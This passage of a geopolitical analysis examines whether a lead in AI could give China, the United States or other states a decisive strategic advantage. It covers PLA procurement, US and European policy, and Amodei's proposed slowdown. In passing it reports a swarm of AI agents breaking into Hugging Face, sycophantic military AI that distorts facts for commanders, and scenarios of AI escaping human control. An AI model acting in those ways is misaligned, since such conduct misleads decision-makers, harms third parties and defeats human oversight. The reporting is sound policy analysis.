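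Overtaking the United States is a much less ambitious goal than gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If the PLA could win a war over Taiwan, it would have overtaken the United States in one important respect, but it could not dictate to Washington, which would still have nuclear weapons. The United States could also adopt the same methods and recover its lead. Kania says she means narrow AI, which does particular kinds of task, not AGI.

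The word "singularity" in her title can mislead readers. Some PLA writers use it for the moment when combat becomes too fast for humans to follow. Commanders would then supervise the machines without approving each decision. Both sides could reach that point, and neither would necessarily dominate the other.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

Public procurement records are the best available evidence of what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset of them. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. None was for a major weapons system.

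Many requests seem designed to counter American strengths:

- **At sea:** The PLA wanted AI to recognise submarines from their sound and combine signals from different sensors. American submarines could play a large part in a war over Taiwan.
- **In space:** It sought algorithms to track satellites and work out which way they are facing, which would help with surveillance or an attack.
- **In command:** One system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others would predict political unrest from news and social media.
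- **In propaganda:** One request described a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes.

Better submarine tracking could eventually threaten nuclear deterrence too, but Probasco and colleagues connect these requests mainly to conventional war. They can't tell whether suppliers delivered working systems or whether the PLA adopted them.

Contract awards are a step closer to actual use. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. The 2,090 with published values totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so these contracts account for roughly one dollar in a thousand. The true total is almost certainly higher, since secret contracts are missing. The number of awards rose by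 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions made up 11 of the 15 suppliers that won the most contracts. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership. This is some evidence that military-civil fusion, a small part of the 2017 plan, now works, though McFaul and colleagues can't say whether the policy caused the change.

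The PLA has also turned to commercial language models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months were for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders but could not verify all of those Jamestown had found, according to The Jerusalem Post.

McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives examples of how the PLA intends to use AI. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training system that worked with DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack". In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents and analyse flight paths. A PLA laboratory requested 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in May 2025, despite American export controls. Sixteen chips can run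 or adapt an existing model, but training a frontier model takes many thousands. The PLA seems to be relying on civilian companies to build the models.

There is less evidence from exercises. In a passage reproduced by Small Wars Journal, the Pentagon reports that in 2024 the PLA practised striking targets at sea and on land, attacking American forces in the Pacific and blocking access to ports, but it does not say what part AI played. According to the Pentagon, China also kept investing in AI in 2024 for military uses such as unmanned systems and surveillance (DefenseScoop, 2025).

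China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at its military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder. The parade did not show how well this equipment works without an operator. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found that weapons advertised as "intelligentized" mostly built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that outsiders struggled to judge how sophisticated they were.

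### What Chinese officers and scholars doubt

Chinese defence experts have published many doubts about whether the PLA can use AI well. A 2024 review by CSET found that they worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors, weak testing and networks that might fail in an intense war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own, and a model trained on exercises may learn patterns that don't hold in real combat.

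*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers. It finds that the PLA wants AI to speed up its kill chains, the steps from finding a target to destroying it. This requires connecting many systems that may not work well together, and the connections could give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

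Trust is another worry. In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu reports that PLA Daily has warned about AI that distorts the facts to please its users. A commander who already favoured an attack might get a confident but false assessment that it would succeed.

The newspaper's standard position is that a human must make the final decision. AI has to remain a "tool guided by human judgment", it said on the last day of 2024, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keywords to count how often PLA Daily returned to this and related subjects:

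| Subject of PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 |
| Commanders' final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 |
| AI and the quality or management of data | 9 | 77 |

The newspaper insisted more strongly on human authority as it wrote more about AI. But the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, controls the newspaper, so the counts show the PLA's official line and not what officers think in private.

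Xi's purges have made that line harder to follow. By January 2026, five of the six officers he had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. Lim thinks Xi may hope that AI can make up for commanders he doesn't trust. In 2017, Kania saw a similar appeal in AI for senior PLA officers, who already tended to bypass their subordinates and give orders directly to units. But she noted that leaders who dislike delegating to people may be just as reluctant to delegate to machines.

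Lim also argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. If the PLA feeds their reports into an AI system, its advice will be wrong. PLA Daily discusses bad data and false reporting, but Lim found no article that linked political pressure to the data behind military AI. The absence of such articles may only mean that nobody can publish criticism of Xi's purges. The problem is smaller for systems that find ships or submarines, because they rely more on sensors than on officers' reports.

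*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in PLA Daily in January 2025, discusses how AGI could affect escalation. Both authors work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI could reduce miscalculation by improving military intelligence, but might also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favours attackers, each side's best defence may be to strike first. They also ask whether anyone could control a machine more intelligent than people.

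Rong and Hu come closer to describing a decisive advantage than Xi does in his published speeches on AI. They suggest that the weaker side in a very unequal contest might have no chance to act, and they want the PLA to guard against an adversary's surprise attack using AGI. But they expect the technology to spread easily, because it is simple to build into weapons systems and has a lower threshold for use than nuclear technology. They think cheap AI-enabled equipment would very likely start a new arms race, which is hard to reconcile with one country keeping a permanent lead.

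Chinese officials expressed similar fears to Gregory Allen, who reported in 2019 that many worried about an arms race in military AI. Some thought states would be quicker to attack unmanned systems because nobody would die, and that the fighting could then escalate. Allen concluded that most of China's leaders nevertheless considered wider military use of AI inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker Norinco, predicted in 2018 that future battlefields would have "no people fighting".

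### Do the soldiers and the civilians disagree?

China's military and civilian leaders differ more in their worries than in what they are trying to build. At a Politburo session in July 2026, Xi told the PLA to "gradually build an intelligent military system" and to judge its modernisation by combat capability, according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). His civilian policy also emphasises putting AI to practical use.

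Military writers are more willing to discuss surprise attacks and AGI, which is unsurprising because their job is to prepare for war. In November 2026 PLA Daily was still describing intelligent technology as changing how war works. But the translator of Rong and Hu's article found no visible follow-up to their discussion of AGI. PLA writers moved on to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek.

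The sharper disagreement may be about how much machines should decide. According to InternetUA, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, wrote in *China Military Science* in 2026 that AI should automate decisions in real time. This goes further than PLA Daily, which usually insists that commanders keep final authority. Another article in the same issue proposed that people and machines make decisions together. If Lim is right about Xi, Xi's view may be closer to Zhu's than to PLA Daily's.

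## How have leaders in Washington read the possibility?

In 2021 a commission created by Congress warned that China might overtake the United States in AI. By September 2026 President Trump was telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. American statements mix three claims of very different strength: that AI matters for national power, that the first country to reach some level of AI wins, and that its win would be permanent. Nearly every official makes the first claim, a few make something like the second, and only one senior official, Vice-President JD Vance, has come close to the third in public.

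### From falling behind to the largest possible lead

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In its March 2021 final report, the commission said that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could become the world leader in AI within ten years. But it did not expect a single winning moment. It wrote that competition in AI was unlike the race to the moon, and applied to AI Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields". For chips, the commissioners set a limited goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China.

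In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. He was speaking to an organisation that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. In foundational technologies such as advanced chips, Sullivan said, the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Biden administration introduced its chip export controls.

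Sullivan's aim has no upper limit, so the United States could not reach it and then stop, as it could with a target of two generations. He didn't say what a very large lead would let the United States do to China. He did make a version of the first claim when he called computing a "force multiplier", meaning that it makes many other technologies more useful.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, spoke more openly after leaving office. He told the New York Times in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable AI would probably arrive during Trump's presidency, and that it would bring major military and intelligence capabilities. So at least one person close to Biden took AGI seriously as a source of power, although he did not say that whoever built it first would stay ahead.

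### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further in November 2024. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their orders its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill them before other work. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the commission's 12 members, who advise Congress but can't make policy.

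The recommendation implies the second claim, because a government has little reason to race for AGI unless it matters who gets there first. The commission's members defended it in milder terms. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is a much weaker claim than saying that being first always decides the balance. He was also describing the first country to exploit a technology, which may not be the country that invented it.

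Congress has not created the programme. The nearest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency. It directs the Energy Department to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion and new materials, but building AGI is not its stated goal.

### "Winning the race" under Trump

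Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, says in its introduction that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Trump's foreword calls for technological dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged". These are the strongest words in any American strategy on the subject. But the plan says the winner will be whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the companies, chips, models and customers that depend on one another. The winner would have the power to set standards and would gain economic and military benefits. A country could win in this sense without reaching AGI first, and it could later lose its lead if its customers left.

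The plan also compares AI to the space race. America won that race, but the moon landing gave it no control over the Soviet Union and did not reduce the number of Soviet missiles.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the idea of a runaway leader in August 2025, writing that people had expected the best model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that the leading models were clustering at similar levels. He wrote this before AI research sped up in 2026, so he may have since changed his mind about self-improvement. He has described winning as a matter of market share, with most of the world using American chips and models.

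Trump's National Security Strategy of November 2025 lists AI among the technologies that will "decide the future of military power". But it criticises earlier American leaders for seeking permanent domination of the entire world, and rejects global domination as an aim for the United States. Washington could still pursue an aim it rejects in a published strategy, but the document does not support the view that it openly seeks a decisive strategic advantage.

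In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid takeoff. Asked whether the United States might need to pause, he wondered whether China would pause too, or whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. That comes close to describing a decisive strategic advantage, but he raised it as a question about a Chinese lead and did not describe what an American lead could achieve.

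Trump's line about winning dates from September 2026, when he spoke at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He didn't explain what the winner would win. Two weeks later he told reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would "keep it that way", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He was describing a lead that has to be defended, which suggests he may not think the race has a finish line.

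His choice of words has since become harder to interpret, because on 29 September he ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). An American government document that mentions super intelligence may now mean any kind of AI, including a chatbot that answers questions about tax returns.

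### What the companies tell the government

AI companies have supplied much of the argument that the United States must stay ahead, usually while asking the government for something. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies lost the right to use copyrighted works. OpenAI thus presented a dispute with authors and publishers as a matter of national security. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry.

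Anthropic gave the fullest version of the case in its May 2026 paper *2028*. The company expects AI to alter the balance of power among nations, and says a government could field a new hacking or drone-control capability within weeks. Its example is Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. This example illustrates how a short lead could matter, at least for software.

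The company rejects the second claim. It says the word "race" falsely implies a finish line, and instead describes an "ongoing contest" on four fronts: the quality of models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

*2028* is less consistent on the third claim. Anthropic writes of "locking in" an American lead, and says an advantage in computing power leads to better algorithms and then to a durable lead in AI. In its preferred future, the lead attracts allies and skilled people, who then strengthen it. This is close to arguing that the lead would be permanent. Yet the company also warns that Washington could lose the advantage through a few bad decisions about chips, and it expects only limited benefits from the lead. The United States would deter attacks,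 shape international rules and still negotiate with Beijing, but with more leverage.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

On 12 September, by contrast, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

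His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could verify that the other side was complying.

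Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also called for tighter limits on China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes his view that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

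The two requests depend on each other. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that, in Amodei's view, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead. The table starts from an American lead of eight months, roughly what US government testers measured in April 2026, and shows what happens if each country's AI progresses at a constant fraction of its ordinary speed.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China draws level | Extra time gained for safety work |
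|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 32 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 100% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 75% | 32 months | 16 months |

In the first row, American companies take 32 months to make 24 months of ordinary progress, so they gain eight months. In the second row, they gain the same eight months sooner. However they spread out the slowdown, they can't gain more than their lead unless China slows down too. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two", which is more than the measured lead, so his plan needs either export controls that work well, as in the bottom row, or an agreement with Beijing.

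The table assumes that an American slowdown would not affect China's speed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues instead that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. If so, a slowdown would shrink the American lead by less than the table suggests.

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to "build AI first". This is the plainest form of the second claim, and it is hard to reconcile with his company's statement in May that there is no finish line.

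### Trump's answer

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX welcomed Amodei's September proposal, but Trump rejected it within two days. Trump called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, Stanciuc reports. He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. On 26 September he compared fears about AI to the "hoax" of global warming and said the people who wanted to slow AI development were trying to stop American progress.

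Trump also ruled out combining efforts with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He and Xi Jinping had just agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei describes the channel as a hotline for reporting incidents. These positions are compatible, since a country can warn a rival about an accident without sharing its models.

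Three days later Trump brought the leading companies to the White House to sign a one-page accord, which he called "morally binding". It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu describes this as self-regulation, though the accord leaves room for later laws. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". Trump had accepted something like Amodei's first step but refused the slowdown it was supposed to make verifiable. In November, at talks with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews reports in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

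Some commentators agreed with Trump, including Leavy (2026), who argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that his instincts were right. Even a cautious slowdown is risky if the winner takes everything, but Trump has not explained why the winner would.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Amodei agrees with Trump about the danger of losing to China. He wrote that he shared Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He said that even if Chinese developers kept control of their systems, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

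Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, calls this "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that "a lead in AI" could mean a lead in benchmark scores, cyberattacks, robotics, factory use or many other things, and that different countries could be ahead in each. A higher score also doesn't produce a drone fleet, because people still have to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to the war.

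As an example of a lead that would matter, he describes Chinese AI that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could neither detect nor repair. Drones are a less convincing example, since they would leave nuclear deterrence intact.

Bauschard also argues that the essay is inconsistent, because Amodei warns that AI might escape human control but assumes that the same systems would obey the Chinese state. This objection is only partly fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the same risk too, and that domination would follow if they avoided it.

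Anthropic has also written that an American lead would give Washington leverage in negotiations, while a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate democracies militarily. The technology would be the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what each government would be willing to do with it. Worrying about Beijing's intentions is reasonable, given how the Communist Party treats its critics at home, but evidence about chips or models can't support a judgement about intentions.

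Other critics distrust Anthropic, which has called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why the industry should police itself. A common limit on the pace of AI development would tend to favour the company already ahead, and stricter controls on China would weaken some of its competitors. A company with a commercial interest can still be right, and Anthropic's call has also brought it a good deal of hostility from the White House.

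### What Washington has paid for and sold

The federal government isn't spending as if it were in a race for a decisive advantage. Schmidt's commission wanted $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators endorsed that figure in 2024, but federal budgets in the mid-2020s provided only around $3 billion a year. Four American technology companies, by contrast, plan to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, more than 20 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $30 billion in today's money. The American effort is therefore enormous, but companies direct it. The government has helped mainly by speeding up permits and offering federal land for data centres.

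The administration's chip sales to China fit the view that winning means market share better than the view that the first country to reach AGI wins. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and Trump approved sales of the H200 that December. A president who believed that AGI would soon settle the contest permanently would be unlikely to sell such chips to his only serious rival in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The administration has since become stricter, and its rule on remote access to chips took effect while Trump's trip to Shenzhen was still in the news.

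Trump may also have made an exception to his refusal to slow down. His administration reportedly asked companies to pause their encryption research, though the reports are disputed. If it did, officials were willing to slow down when a particular discovery frightened them enough.

Congress is considering more general limits. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities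 grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so the bills' prospects may improve, but Trump could veto them. Their sponsors accept that a safety review might delay American companies somewhat. If a lead of a few months were decisive, that delay would be serious, and 18 months would be a long wait for protection against an AI that might escape control.

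## How have leaders in Russia, Europe and elsewhere read it?

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after China issued its national AI plan, Vladimir Putin said that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". This is the best-known description of AI as a winner-take-all contest, and taken literally, it describes a decisive strategic advantage. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits him with moving the subject from laboratories to the forefront of international politics. But Russia has never been close to leading in AI. Few other governments expect to lead either, and most worry about depending on whoever does.

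### Putin's talk to students

Putin was in the Yaroslavl region to give an "open lesson" for the start of the school year. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) put the expected online audience at more than a million schoolchildren. In his opening remarks, Putin told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia, or better technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He did not mention AI in those remarks. His comment about ruling the world came separately, so it was probably not a prepared statement of policy.

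He also said "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", as AP's *Putin* (2017) reports. According to the news site GantNews, he promised that if Russia became the leader in AI, it would share the technology with the rest of the world, as it does with nuclear technology. Russia sells reactors but not bombs, and buyers such as Turkey and Bangladesh then rely on Russian fuel and engineers for years. Sharing AI this way would let Moscow gain customers and influence while keeping its lead.

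Putin predicted at the same event that countries would fight future wars with drones, and that a side that lost its drones would have to surrender. That might be true of a country without nuclear weapons, but Russia could still destroy its enemy's cities after losing every drone it had.

### Russia's later position

In May 2019 Putin told officials that anyone who secured a monopoly in AI would rule the world. This was narrower than his first claim, because a leader with close competitors has no monopoly. That October he approved a national AI strategy running to 2030. His emphasis later moved from world power to control over the AI that Russians use. In November 2023 he complained that Western models ignored Russian culture and called their dominance in Russia unacceptable. Two years later he said that Russia needed its own language models as a matter of sovereignty, and that AI should add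 more than 11 trillion roubles (about $136 billion) to the economy by 2030.

Russia's resources fit the more modest aim. In 2021 the technology company Yandex unveiled Chervonenkis, then the country's highest-ranked supercomputer, with 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. Each is about a third as fast as an H100, so the machine equals roughly 500 H100s. That is less than 1% of the estimated capacity of China's Horinger site, and Russia would need more than 2,000 such machines to match Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Russia may have larger, unlisted clusters, but sanctions have blocked legal purchases of advanced chips since 2022, and many AI specialists have emigrated. A 2024 index from the British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in AI.

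At the start of 2025 the Kremlin published an order from Putin telling the government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that builds language models, to work with China on AI. Russia can still use less advanced AI in war. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that it had found an Nvidia computer in a Russian drone designed to choose its own targets. But Russia's main protection against a much stronger AI power is its nuclear arsenal, so it has more to fear than most countries from AI that could defeat nuclear deterrence.

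### Europe's fear of dependence

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has spoken about human-level AI more openly than most leaders. In 2025 she told an EU budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, where they say AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, possibly earlier.

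Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe is not ready for AGI. European companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, not much further than China's. Compute is a bigger weakness, because Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and pays much more for electricity than the United States does. They warn that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline. They want von der Leyen to commission a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

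The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 proposes up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip matched an H100, all five would have less than half the capacity of Colossus 2, a single American site. With chips twice as fast, they would come close to its 2026 capacity.

France has relied more on private money. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment, including a data-centre campus financed by the United Arab Emirates. He compared the investment to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project.

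European leaders usually justify such spending as a way to avoid dependence. "A European AI is crucial for our independence," von der Leyen said in 2025, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge*. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) again stressed independence when she described Europe's reliance on imported fossil fuels and Chinese raw materials. Such independence would let Europe refuse other countries' demands but not impose its own.

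### Europe's answer to the call for a slowdown

Von der Leyen gave that address four days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and she supported him. In the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), she promised to bring together the main frontier labs to discuss how Europe can help them "pace the frontier". She reasoned that if the people building the technology thought it should slow down, Europe should think so too, according to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026). She gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. She also promised to work more closely with Canada and Britain on safety, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

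Germany had sounded less enthusiastic two days earlier. B.T.'s *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for its digital ministry saying that halting development was not a viable option for Europe, because digital sovereignty requires more development. Amodei had asked companies only to slow down, so the ministry was rejecting something he had not proposed. A fuller account on the Chinese news site iFeng says the ministry took the developers' warnings seriously, thought effective regulation would need both the United States and China, and was raising the subject in the G7 group of rich democracies.

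German ministers see safety and self-sufficiency as parts of the same problem. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for stronger safeguards and for Europe to build its own AI industry faster (Asharq Al-Awsat, *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach*, 2026). In November, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*, 2026).

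A slowdown would hurt Europe less than the leaders in AI, and might help European companies catch up. But Europe has limited power to cause one. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics in the European Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are based elsewhere.

The EU's main power over those developers is its control of access to its market. In September it told companies that they must prove they comply with its safety rules to operate there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Because these rules apply to models offered in Europe, they would do little to stop an American company from training a stronger model and using it only at home. A government seeking a decisive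 advantage would probably want such a model.

### Britain, India and the Gulf

The British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 calls for the country to make AI as well as buy it. The plan aims for British companies to lead important parts of the industry, so that Britain gains economically and has some influence over how others build and govern AI. It also recommends at least a 20-fold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030.

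India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, put more emphasis on access. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he called for open-source systems and said that everyone, especially people in poorer countries, should be able to use AI. He said India was building its own language model to suit its many languages and giving start-ups and researchers cheap computing. The government had assembled about 38,000 processors for this by late 2025. Those could support a lot of useful work, but one European gigafactory would have more than twice as many.

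*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) groups India with South Korea and Singapore as swing states that benefit from not choosing a side too early. They delay commitments, cooperate with different powers on different issues, and help rivals agree on common rules. This gives them more room to bargain, as long as both sides still want their cooperation.

The Gulf states want to host the computing that others need. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about a fifth of the total for all China's data centres in 2026. According to the announcement, American cloud companies could use it to serve nearly half of the world's population. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) attributes the Gulf's competitive advantage mainly to cheap fossil-fuel energy. The Emirates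 would gain income and some bargaining power, but the United States controls the supply of the chips.

### A bleak forecast for middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that none of these strategies would protect a middle power, a country with considerable resources but not enough to compete with the United States or China. The paper assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI. It focuses on scenarios like Aschenbrenner's, in which automated AI research drives progress in every other field, including weapons, and the leader's advantage can only grow.

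Under these assumptions, the superpowers race to build superintelligence, and the race ends in one of three ways. The winner dominates the world permanently, a losing superpower starts a war to stop it, or the AI escapes human control with catastrophic results.

A middle power could ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then choose to respect its ally's independence. The ally would have "absolutely no recourse" if it didn't. A neutral country would face the same risks of war and runaway AI, so an alliance would mainly affect how the winner treated the country.

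Middle powers could also suffer if AI stopped improving before this point. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that American or Chinese companies might automate much of these countries' economies, leaving the countries with less diplomatic leverage. Even weaker AI might undermine nuclear deterrence.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that skill at AI research determines every other factor. If factories, energy, adoption and nuclear weapons also matter, a country can be well behind in AI and still be hard to coerce. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* reaches a similar conclusion about catching up, but only if AI can rapidly improve itself. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat the question as unsettled in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They note that some people expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs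 quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive.

The model also undervalues nuclear weapons. According to the model, middle powers can't rely on them to stop a superpower's AI programme, because the red lines would be vague and the only punishment would be enormous. That is persuasive, since few people would believe that France would risk its own destruction over a training run in Texas. But to stay independent, France, Britain and India only need to deter an invasion or an ultimatum, and a threat to retaliate for those is much easier to believe. An essay from Forethought accordingly advises middle powers that have a secure second strike to maintain it.

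### What a country that is behind can do

The quickest way for a country to get good AI is to ally with a country that leads in it. Chatham House describes one version, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The guarantee may not last. The United States signed a technology agreement with Britain in September 2025, then paused it that December over trade disagreements.

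An ally could ask the leading state to build protections into its AI. Patell and Guest suggest that the leading state could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Forethought similarly wants middle powers to ensure that any superintelligence would refuse to overpower them. Such a rule would give an ally some protection, provided the ally could check that the leading state had not secretly trained another version without it.

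Building a national model avoids that problem but costs far more. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) expects countries with more control over their AI to hold a strategic advantage over those with less. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching the spending of American technology companies. It recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. For example, a hospital system or an army may not need the world's best model if it has a good one that no foreign government can switch off.

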